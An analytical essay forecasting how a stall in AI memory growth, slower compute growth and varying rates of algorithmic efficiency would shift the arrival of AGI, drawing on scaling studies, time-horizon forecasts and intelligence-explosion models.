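The developer still has the same training compute in 2028, about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, but must use it to train a model with fewer total parameters. The 240-trillion-parameter model is very sparse, with 30 total parameters for each active one. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), a study of mixture-of-experts models, found that with training compute fixed, sparser models with more total parameters made smaller prediction errors. That comparison did not account for memory and communication. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern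 at all five compute budgets it considers, so a cap on total parameters increases prediction error whatever the budget.

The projection assumes that a 30-to-1 model gets about six times as much out of its training compute as a dense model, in which every parameter is active, and that an 8-to-1 model gets about three times as much. With the 2028 compute, a dense model would have about 12 trillion parameters and fit under the cap, but an 8-to-1 model would have about 75 trillion and exceed it. The best model that fits is between the two in sparsity, so the developer loses a factor of two to six in effective compute. If the gain rises smoothly with sparsity, that model has about 1.7 total parameters per active one, and the loss is a factor of about 4.5.

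The delay in years is the logarithm of the loss divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. In the projection, training compute grows about fifteenfold from 2026 to 2028, or 3.9 times a year. Genewein and colleagues give nearly the same rate, about fourfold a year, for the largest training runs over the past decade. They estimate tenfold yearly growth for effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms.

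| Loss of effective compute | Delay at 3.9 times a year | Delay at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| Factor of 4.5 | 13 months | 8 months |
| Factor of 6 | 16 months | 9 months |

The shorter delays apply if algorithms keep improving at the usual rate. But some of that improvement has come from making models sparser, and the freeze would block further gains of that kind. The true delay is therefore probably between the two columns.

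The loss may be smaller than a factor of 4.5. At a sparsity of around 30 to 1, a sparse model needs about six times as much training text per active parameter as a dense model, and in the projection, developers run short of fresh text by 2028. Some of the sixfold gain might therefore not have materialized even without a stall. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that mixture-of-experts models can beat dense ones even under a memory limit, which suggests that developers would not have to give up sparsity entirely. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, denser models did better on reading comprehension than sparse ones with the same prediction error.

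A longer freeze would cause a larger loss. In 2027 the ideal 8-to-1 model has 30 trillion parameters, and shrinking it to 20 trillion would add only about two months. By 2029 even a dense model would need about 35 trillion parameters, which would no longer fit, and the loss would exceed a factor of six.

A freeze at 20 trillion is also a severe assumption, because it requires both capacity and bandwidth to stop growing. Nvidia's Rubin rack has no more memory than the GB300 rack, but reads it so much faster that a company can run a model across four racks in a pipeline. Even at the lower bandwidth Nvidia now lists, four racks just meet the speed target, and together they hold 83 trillion parameters. If capacity per rack stayed flat and nothing else changed, the 2028 developer could use an 8-to-1 model and would lose only a factor of two.

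### What a compute slowdown does to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a detailed forecast of how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay gains in METR's time horizon. No one has published a comparable forecast for a memory stall.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles within months at a fixed proportion of the growth rate of experimental compute. Both sources of progress then depend on how fast compute grows.

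From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and the compute spent on research and development both grew at roughly constant exponential rates. Whitfill and colleagues infer that the two growth rates are proportional:

**future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)**

If the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, a milestone ten doublings away when the slowdown begins would arrive 70 months late.

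The result depends on the assumption that research labor, whether human or AI, does not limit algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research make progress faster and faster without extra hardware. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute.

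One test of the model compared different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the training compute differs. The model implies a straight line between the logarithm of compute and the logarithm of the time horizon, with the same slope for both families. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. Correcting for some models' inefficient balance of parameters and training data raised that to 95%. On the corrected slope, ten times the training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

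This evidence is limited because it covers only two families, many of the horizons are estimates from benchmark scores, and the gains seem to level off for the largest models. The same method implies that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3.5 a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and data from Epoch AI. To convert dollars to FLOP, they guessed which chips OpenAI used and how efficiently it ran them. For later years they used OpenAI's own projections to 2030, reported by the news site The Information in September 2025, and assumed that growth then continued at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute roughly follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

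| Milestone | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of one week | 50% | 2 years |
| Tasks of one month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Tasks of one month | 80% | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after 2028. Diminishing returns to compute would make the delays even longer. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that flattens as compute rises, which matched the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. With that curve, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

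The time horizon has since doubled faster than every seven months, the rate the projection started from. In May 2026 the best measured horizon at 80% success was 3 hours and 6 minutes. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 5.8 doublings away. At the AI Futures Project's doubling times of 4 to 5.5 months, models would reach that horizon between spring 2028 and the start of 2029, before the slowdown had much effect, and most of the seven-year delay would disappear. If AI's own contribution to research explains the faster pace, the assumption that labor does not matter is also wrong.

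### What carries over from compute to memory

If a memory shortage reduces the number of AI chips, compute grows more slowly and the forecast applies directly. TrendForce's estimates imply that the big cloud companies will spend about 9% less on everything except memory in 2027 than in 2026. That spending would have risen by half if memory had kept its 2026 share of their budgets. If the money left after memory is a fair guide to how much computing equipment the companies can buy, they could buy about 40% less than they otherwise would have. At the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in new capacity, that would set them back six or seven months.

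The formula applies differently when memory limits model size, because a cap reduces the developer's effective compute by a certain amount but does not directly change how fast compute grows. At the slope from the Llama and Qwen models, a 4.5-fold loss of effective compute roughly halves the time horizon. This puts the developer one doubling behind, which is four months at the recent rate or seven at the older one. That delay is about half the 8 to 13 months in the size calculation.

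Little evidence suggests that progress has depended on memory per chip in the way Whitfill and colleagues think it depends on compute. Nvidia's leading chips stayed at 80 gigabytes of memory from 2020 to 2023, and METR's trend showed no matching pause. But developers kept buying more chips, so their total memory kept rising. The episode is therefore evidence only that progress can continue through a pause of about three years in memory per chip.

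A related model from the AI forecasting community, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, estimates how much a sudden cut in hardware would slow takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself beyond human level. It estimates that an AI company with a tenth of its research compute would take about six times as long to get through takeoff, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, halving the compute would make takeoff last about 1.7 times as long.

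The slowdown is less than tenfold because a tenfold cut in compute slows software improvements by less than a factor of ten. The company also keeps the models it has already trained, so a cut in hardware slows new training and experiments without reducing its existing capabilities. The same would be true of a memory shortage. In this model, progress depends much more on compute for experiments than on how many AI researchers the company can run, so a shortage that mainly reduced the number of AI researchers would slow progress less than one that cut the supply of chips for experiments.

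### Money and lead times after 2028

Compute may grow more slowly after about 2028 even if memory does not stall. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from 2025, argues that developers will run out of money to keep up the current pace. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips. The essay projects that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power of the GPT-4 system, or growth of 3.55 times a year. It estimates that the Abilene system will cost $22 billion to $28 billion. On the same trend, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

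*thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a similar figure for a 5-gigawatt campus, with $140 billion for computing equipment and another $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power.

If spending on the largest system stops rising, its computing power grows only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4 times a year. The essay projects 2,000-fold growth from 2022 to 2028. At the slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until 2050.

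One commenter on the essay, counting chips instead of dollars, estimated that chip production could keep growing 1.3 times a year and efficiency 1.2 times, for total growth of 1.56 times a year, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. Chip sellers' profit margins could also shrink as demand slowed, but according to the essay this would save less than three years. The argument applies only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by the end of the decade. With the industry's capital spending already approaching $1 trillion a year, $140 billion for one system looks less daunting than it did in 2025, but $770 billion would still be most of a year's spending.

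Epoch AI gives a different reason for a slowdown, which is that larger projects take longer to build. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model.

| Main task | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
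| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much larger one, so a longer lead time also postpones the next decision. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would own $1 trillion worth by about 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035, because the waits accumulate from one round to the next.

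This applies to a company's total compute, and training runs could keep growing quickly for another year or two if the company gave them a larger share. Builders can also work faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed the first part of its Colossus data center in 122 days. Epoch AI's chip data showed no clear slowdown by October 2026.

Memory companies face the same kind of wait, and SK Hynix's new factories will not reach volume production before 2028 or 2029. If those factories end the shortage, a stall that began in 2026 would last two or three years. Under strict need, a temporary stall cannot delay AGI by more than its own length, so this one would delay it by at most two or three years.

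The delays from a memory stall and a compute slowdown do not simply add together. In the worked example, compute would take 20 years to be ready if it doubled only every four years. A five-year freeze in memory growth would then add no delay, because memory would be ready after 15 years.

But if the stall lasts, slower compute growth makes it harder to overcome by other means. With growth of 1.4 times a year, hardware alone would take between two and just over five years to make up the two- to sixfold loss from a cap of 20 trillion parameters. At the projection's growth rate in 2028, making up the same loss would take 6 to 16 months.

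The effects might also be delayed. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff, it would take two or three years for the rate of algorithmic progress to halve. Researchers would still have ideas to try on the hardware they already had.

### Training one system and running many

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes a common view in San Francisco of how AI could transform research. In this view, a company creates an AI system as good as its top researchers, then runs millions of copies of it. A memory stall would affect these two steps very differently.

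Training the first system takes little of a large developer's memory. At 8 gigabytes per billion parameters, training the 240-trillion-parameter model takes about 1,900 terabytes, which is what 93 GB300 racks hold. A developer with several gigawatts of computing has thousands of racks.

The company could also run that model on GB300 racks if it accepted slow responses. Twelve racks in a pipeline would hold it, and each pass would take 234 milliseconds. At three tokens per pass, each user would get about 13 tokens a second instead of 80. That is too slow for many products but fast enough for research tasks that can run overnight. If a forecaster dates AGI from the first system that can do the work at any speed, the memory freeze may delay that date very little.

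Reinforcement learning is the main exception, because a round of 100,000-token attempts would take more than two hours at 13 tokens a second. About 1,000 rounds would fit into 90 days, compared with 6,200 at 80 tokens a second. A developer that relied heavily on reinforcement learning would probably choose a smaller model.

Running many copies takes far more memory because each copy needs its own KV cache. Suppose a 10-trillion-parameter model stores 330,000 bytes per token of context, as Llama 3 70B does, though a model that large would probably store more. Each copy working with 100,000 tokens then needs 33 gigabytes. One GB300 rack can hold the parameters and the caches for about 475 copies. A million copies would take about 2,100 racks, or 150,000 processors, which is less than 2% of the AI chips shipped since 2022, measured by bandwidth. A hundred million copies would take 15 million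 processors, which is more than the total shipped since 2022 by the same measure.

Each copy uses about 44 gigabytes of HBM, including a share of the parameters. That much memory would cost about $440 at roughly 2024 prices and $1,000 to $1,900 at TrendForce's forecast prices for 2027, which is small compared with a professional's salary. Even at the higher prices, memory would be unlikely to push such a system over the cost limit in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which allows up to five times the cost of human labor.

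The quantity of memory could be a much bigger obstacle than its price. If total memory bandwidth keeps growing about fourfold a year, the world could run ten times as many copies in less than two years. If yearly production stayed flat instead, the same increase would take about 12 years, not counting gains from better algorithms.

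## How far algorithmic efficiency moves the date

Better algorithms bring AGI closer by shrinking the hardware requirement while hardware grows. In the date formula the two rates add. If hardware doubles every T years and the requirement halves every S years, the gap closes by 1/T + 1/S doublings each year:

**date = today + log2(R ÷ H) ÷ (1/T + 1/S)**

Suppose memory doubles every four years and the memory AGI needs halves every four years. The shortfall then halves every two years, so a 32-fold shortfall closes in 10 years, instead of the 20 it would take without the efficiency gains. If memory never grew again, efficiency gains alone would still close it in 20 years, so the freeze would delay AGI but not rule it out.

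Researchers disagree widely about how fast requirements fall, and nearly all their estimates are for training compute.

### Estimates from published models

The usual measure is how much less training compute developers need each year to match an earlier result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put the saving at a factor of three a year from 2012 to 2023. The method in *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and its amount of training text D:

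**error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

E is the error no model can avoid, N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Better algorithms act like a bigger model and more text, so the researchers let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the calendar year, then fitted the growth rates to the results of 230 models. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency runs from 1.5 times to 64 times.

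*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a later study also led by Anson Ho, used test scores instead of prediction error. Benchmarks are hard to use over long periods because models soon reach the top score, so the study put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, on which a model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Researchers can then compare the compute used to train equally able models released years apart. The main estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 2 to 50. Two alternative methods gave factors of 10 and 20.

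The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of 12 scores on a combined benchmark index, it draws a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The median slope implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average with subjective weights gives a factor of about 60.

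That average depends heavily on one of the 12 slopes, which range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The steepest covers just seven months, and leaving out that score would lower the average from about 60 to 25. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute explained the result. Removing both lowered the average only to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic's own forecast for one score implied a 13-fold saving over the following year, so the two sides disagreed more about the method than about the rate.

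MIRI measured how quickly developers catch up with a result that someone has already achieved. Followers know that the result is possible, and they can train small models on the output of larger ones. The first company to build AGI will have neither advantage. The date of the first AGI depends on progress at the frontier, which is hard to measure because nobody trained an old design with today's compute to see how well it would perform. A catch-up rate is better suited to estimating how soon others could follow. If the compute needed falls 16-fold each year, matching the first AGI would take a thousandth of the original compute after about two and a half years.

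The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the later estimates also capture some of the gains from further training, including training to reason at length. But a reasoning model does more computation for each answer, so part of the apparent saving in training is computation moved to running the model.

### Lower estimates from experiments

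Training old and new designs side by side avoids some of these problems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and removed its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, which is less than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate savings would give.

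The transformer's lead grew with scale, reaching 29-fold within the tested range. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets and adding an estimate for mixture-of-experts models gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or a factor of 2.1 per year.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using the 2025 design and text together, instead of the 2019 pair, reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year. This is less than the factor of 44 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

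*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, estimates that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the gain from the transformer itself. It counts better data separately.

These experimental rates are probably too low for frontier developers, who use proprietary data and far more compute and gain much from reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guesses that algorithmic efficiency improves about tenfold a year when later training stages are included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He also acknowledges that his first study wrongly assumed all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. Correcting for this could make the growth rate it estimated as much as nine times slower.

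*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given capability varies between developers by up to a factor of 61. Improvements that all developers shared reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 7.5, while training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. Measured in doublings, compute contributed about four times as much as the shared improvements.

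The table applies several of these rates to a thousandfold gap in training compute. In the third column, physical compute is assumed to grow 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for new chip capacity, and in the last it is assumed to stop growing.

| Source of the rate | Saving per year | Wait if compute grows | Wait if compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | none | 7.5 years | never |
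| Dwarkesh Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 5.1 years | 15 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 4.2 years | 9.3 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The choice of efficiency rate moves the date by two and a half years if compute keeps growing, and by more than 11 years if compute freezes, so the dispute over the rate matters most to forecasters worried about a hardware stall. A rate between two and six seems reasonable for a first AGI, since the experiments leave out some gains and the catch-up estimates include advantages that a leader lacks.

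### Whether the gains compound

Extending a yearly rate of improvement over a decade assumes that earlier gains still apply when later ones arrive. Hardware price cuts fit this assumption, since a chip at half the price makes every program cheaper to run. But algorithmic gains can stop applying as models grow or tests change. A filter that selects the best tenth of all web pages is useful to a developer with text to spare, while a much larger model may need the other nine tenths as well. Training data that helps a small model pass an old test may do nothing for the largest models on a new one. If each year's threefold gain applies to something different, three years of gains do not make frontier training 27 times as efficient.

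Defenders of the usual method reply that the best-known improvements have lasted. Transformers still beat LSTMs, and developers still use the balance of model size and training text that researchers worked out in 2022. Direct comparisons partly support both sides. In one, six years of changes to the transformer cut the compute needed on the same text fivefold, so the gains did accumulate, but efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year.

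Gains from better data seem less likely to last as models grow than gains from better design. Dwarkesh Patel and Han suggest that careful selection matters most for small models like theirs. Large models have room for lower-quality text, and a developer who filters too strictly must repeat the remaining text dozens of times. Most of the saving in their experiment came from data, so much of it may not carry over to frontier models. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also attributes most of the measured progress to data, although he saw signs that year that new architectures and training methods were starting to contribute more.

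### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress in their reconstruction, measured in doublings, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and training text. Both changes save more compute as training runs get larger. For a developer with a very small compute budget of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than hardware did.

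The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more compute. The design appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. But it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the yearly gain over that baseline is zero. A forecaster who starts from today's models needs the rate relative to those models, which may be much lower than the historical rate.

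If scale explains most past gains in algorithmic efficiency, slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, and the waits in the table's last column are too short.

But the evidence for this is thin. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and extending the LSTM results to 2023 budgets requires extrapolating across about five powers of ten. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than scale does.

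### Methods that save memory

A method can save a lot of memory without saving any training compute. Dwarkesh Patel and Han note that one common way of shrinking the KV cache does not change their efficiency figures. The rates above therefore cannot simply be used as S when memory is the constraint.

One comparison suggests that memory needs have also fallen fast. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while gpt-oss-20b's 21 billion fit in a file of about 14 gigabytes. That is a 25-fold reduction in just over five years, or a halving about every 13 months, whereas HBM on Nvidia's leading chip took 2.2 years to double. The comparison covers only two models and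 one test, and developers of newer models have had more opportunity to train for that test.

About eightfold of that saving came from having fewer parameters, and the rest came from storing each one in fewer bits. Lower precision reduces both the memory capacity and the bandwidth a model needs. DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, would fill 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 671 at 8 bits and 336 at 4. But a parameter cannot take up less than one bit, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out. Going below four bits could therefore save at most another factor of four, a one-time gain worth 4.4 years of growth in HBM per chip. Keeping models accurate may well require more than one bit per parameter.

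KV-cache compression matters most for long conversations and large numbers of users. Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads, but each group of eight shares one set of stored numbers, which reduces the cache from about 2.6 million bytes per token to 330,000. DeepSeek's V3 compresses the cache further, to 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, or about 70,000 bytes per token at two bytes per number. Early versions of this sharing made models perform worse, but later ones recovered most of the loss.

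With a cache as compact as V3's, a GB300 rack could hold about 2,200 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model instead of 475, with each copy working with 100,000 tokens. A company could then run a million copies as AI workers on about 450 racks instead of 2,100, provided the racks had enough bandwidth and computing power.

**Distillation** trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or 13 in another study, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation accounts for most of the fall in the compute needed to run a model of given quality. Distillation could greatly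 reduce the memory needed for later copies of an AGI, but not for the first one, because someone must build the large model before a small one can imitate it.

Predicting several tokens at once, the basis of speculative decoding, reduces the memory bandwidth needed per token, but not the memory capacity. DeepSeek reported that V3 predicted one extra token correctly 85 to 90% of the time, which made generation about 1.8 times as fast. If every further prediction were also right 85% of the time, two predictions would yield an average of 2.6 tokens per pass and three would yield 3.2. Each added prediction helps less because it counts only if all the earlier ones were right.

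### Savings in compute that cost memory

Mixture-of-experts models use compute more efficiently than dense models but use memory less efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it does roughly as much arithmetic as a dense model an eighteenth of its size, but the operator must still keep all the parameters in memory.

In the projection for 2028, the 240-trillion-parameter sparse model gets about six times as much out of its training compute as the best dense model, a gain worth about nine months. It also needs 20 times the memory, and memory per scale-up system would take six years to grow that much if it keeps doubling every 1.4 years. Developers should therefore build the sparse model only if they have plenty of memory, and a denser one otherwise. If memory is the binding constraint, a forecast that counts the sixfold gain but leaves out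 the extra memory will give too early a date.

Reasoning models make a similar exchange. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, but these models need more memory when they run. At 330,000 bytes per token, the cache grows from a third of a gigabyte for a 1,000-token answer to 33 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens of reasoning.

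The traffic grows faster still, because the model rereads the whole cache for each new token. Over 100,000 tokens the cache averages 16.5 gigabytes, so the model reads about 1,650 terabytes. That would take up the entire bandwidth of an H100 for eight minutes, compared with a twentieth of a second for the 1,000-token answer, because a hundred times as many tokens require 10,000 times as much cache traffic. V3's smaller cache would cut the eight minutes to under two, but letting the model reason for twice as many tokens would use up most of that saving.

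### What could make the date later

Developers may be using up the easiest gains. Most of the text datasets Dwarkesh Patel and Han compared were selected from the same web crawl, and better selection from a fixed supply can improve the data only so much. They did not test synthetic data, which AI companies use widely and might extend that supply.

Engineering improvements have limits too. Nanochat, a small open project, matched GPT-2's performance for $73 in training costs, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from better use of the chips. The split is a guess, but it shows why the next 600-fold saving may be harder to achieve. Chip utilization cannot exceed 100%, and developers who already filter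 web text well cannot get the same gain from filtering again.

Some gains credited to algorithms may also come from hardware. If a new chip supports 4-bit arithmetic and engineers adapt a model to use it, the company may report the gain as algorithmic progress when a forecaster has already counted the chip's higher speed. Multiplying the hardware and algorithmic rates would then count the same improvement twice.

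Research needs hardware, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers can identify those ideas only by running large tests. If a memory shortage reduced the supply of AI chips, they could run fewer of these tests, which would slow the search for ways around the shortage.

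### What could make the date earlier

A new architecture could bring years of algorithmic progress at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a much larger share to it, 72% of the gains they measured. A successor might also ease the memory problem. The older LSTM keeps a record of fixed size however long the text is, and a design that did the same without losing the transformer's abilities would remove the growing KV cache. But one large jump in the past decade is not enough to estimate when another will come, and some improvements are hard to recognize until someone has trained a large model with them.

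AI that speeds up AI research is the more immediate possibility. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether progress could keep accelerating with no additional hardware or human researchers. In his model, this requires AI to take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough and to become efficient enough for the same hardware to supply ever more research. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that humans still have to do hold up the rest, and if it only becomes more capable, the same hardware is spread over more and more tasks.

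Each condition has a threshold because ideas get harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating, efficiency must more than double each time cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli estimates that it increases by 1.07 doublings, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The matching estimate for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency was weaker than capability in 80%.

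The result depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth showed acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. His model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so 49% is probably too high if either is a bottleneck. It includes the hardware that runs the AI researchers, which memory often limits. A smaller KV cache could therefore help automated research even if it didn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

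Several earlier analyses of an intelligence explosion assumed that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. Epoch AI notes that a true rate of tenfold would make an explosion more likely. But if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, research effort achieved less than those analyses assumed, which would make an explosion less likely. Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, though still possible.

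A lack of data might also slow progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such bottlenecks would slow an explosion but not stop it. Dwarkesh Patel and Han relay another argument for acceleration from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Automated researchers could improve text collections themselves, because that work is largely a matter of trying a change, training a model and measuring the result.

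Direct evidence in late 2026 on whether AI is speeding up algorithmic progress is mixed. METR reported that the pace had doubled at Anthropic, but Ramez Naam's figures from OpenAI show a slower pace. If AI did double the pace, the yearly saving in training compute would rise from threefold to ninefold. A thousandfold gap in training compute would then close in 2.2 years instead of 3.4 if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, or in about three years instead of six if compute stayed flat. The effect on memory could be larger or smaller, because METR measured progress in test scores, not in the number of bytes a model needs.
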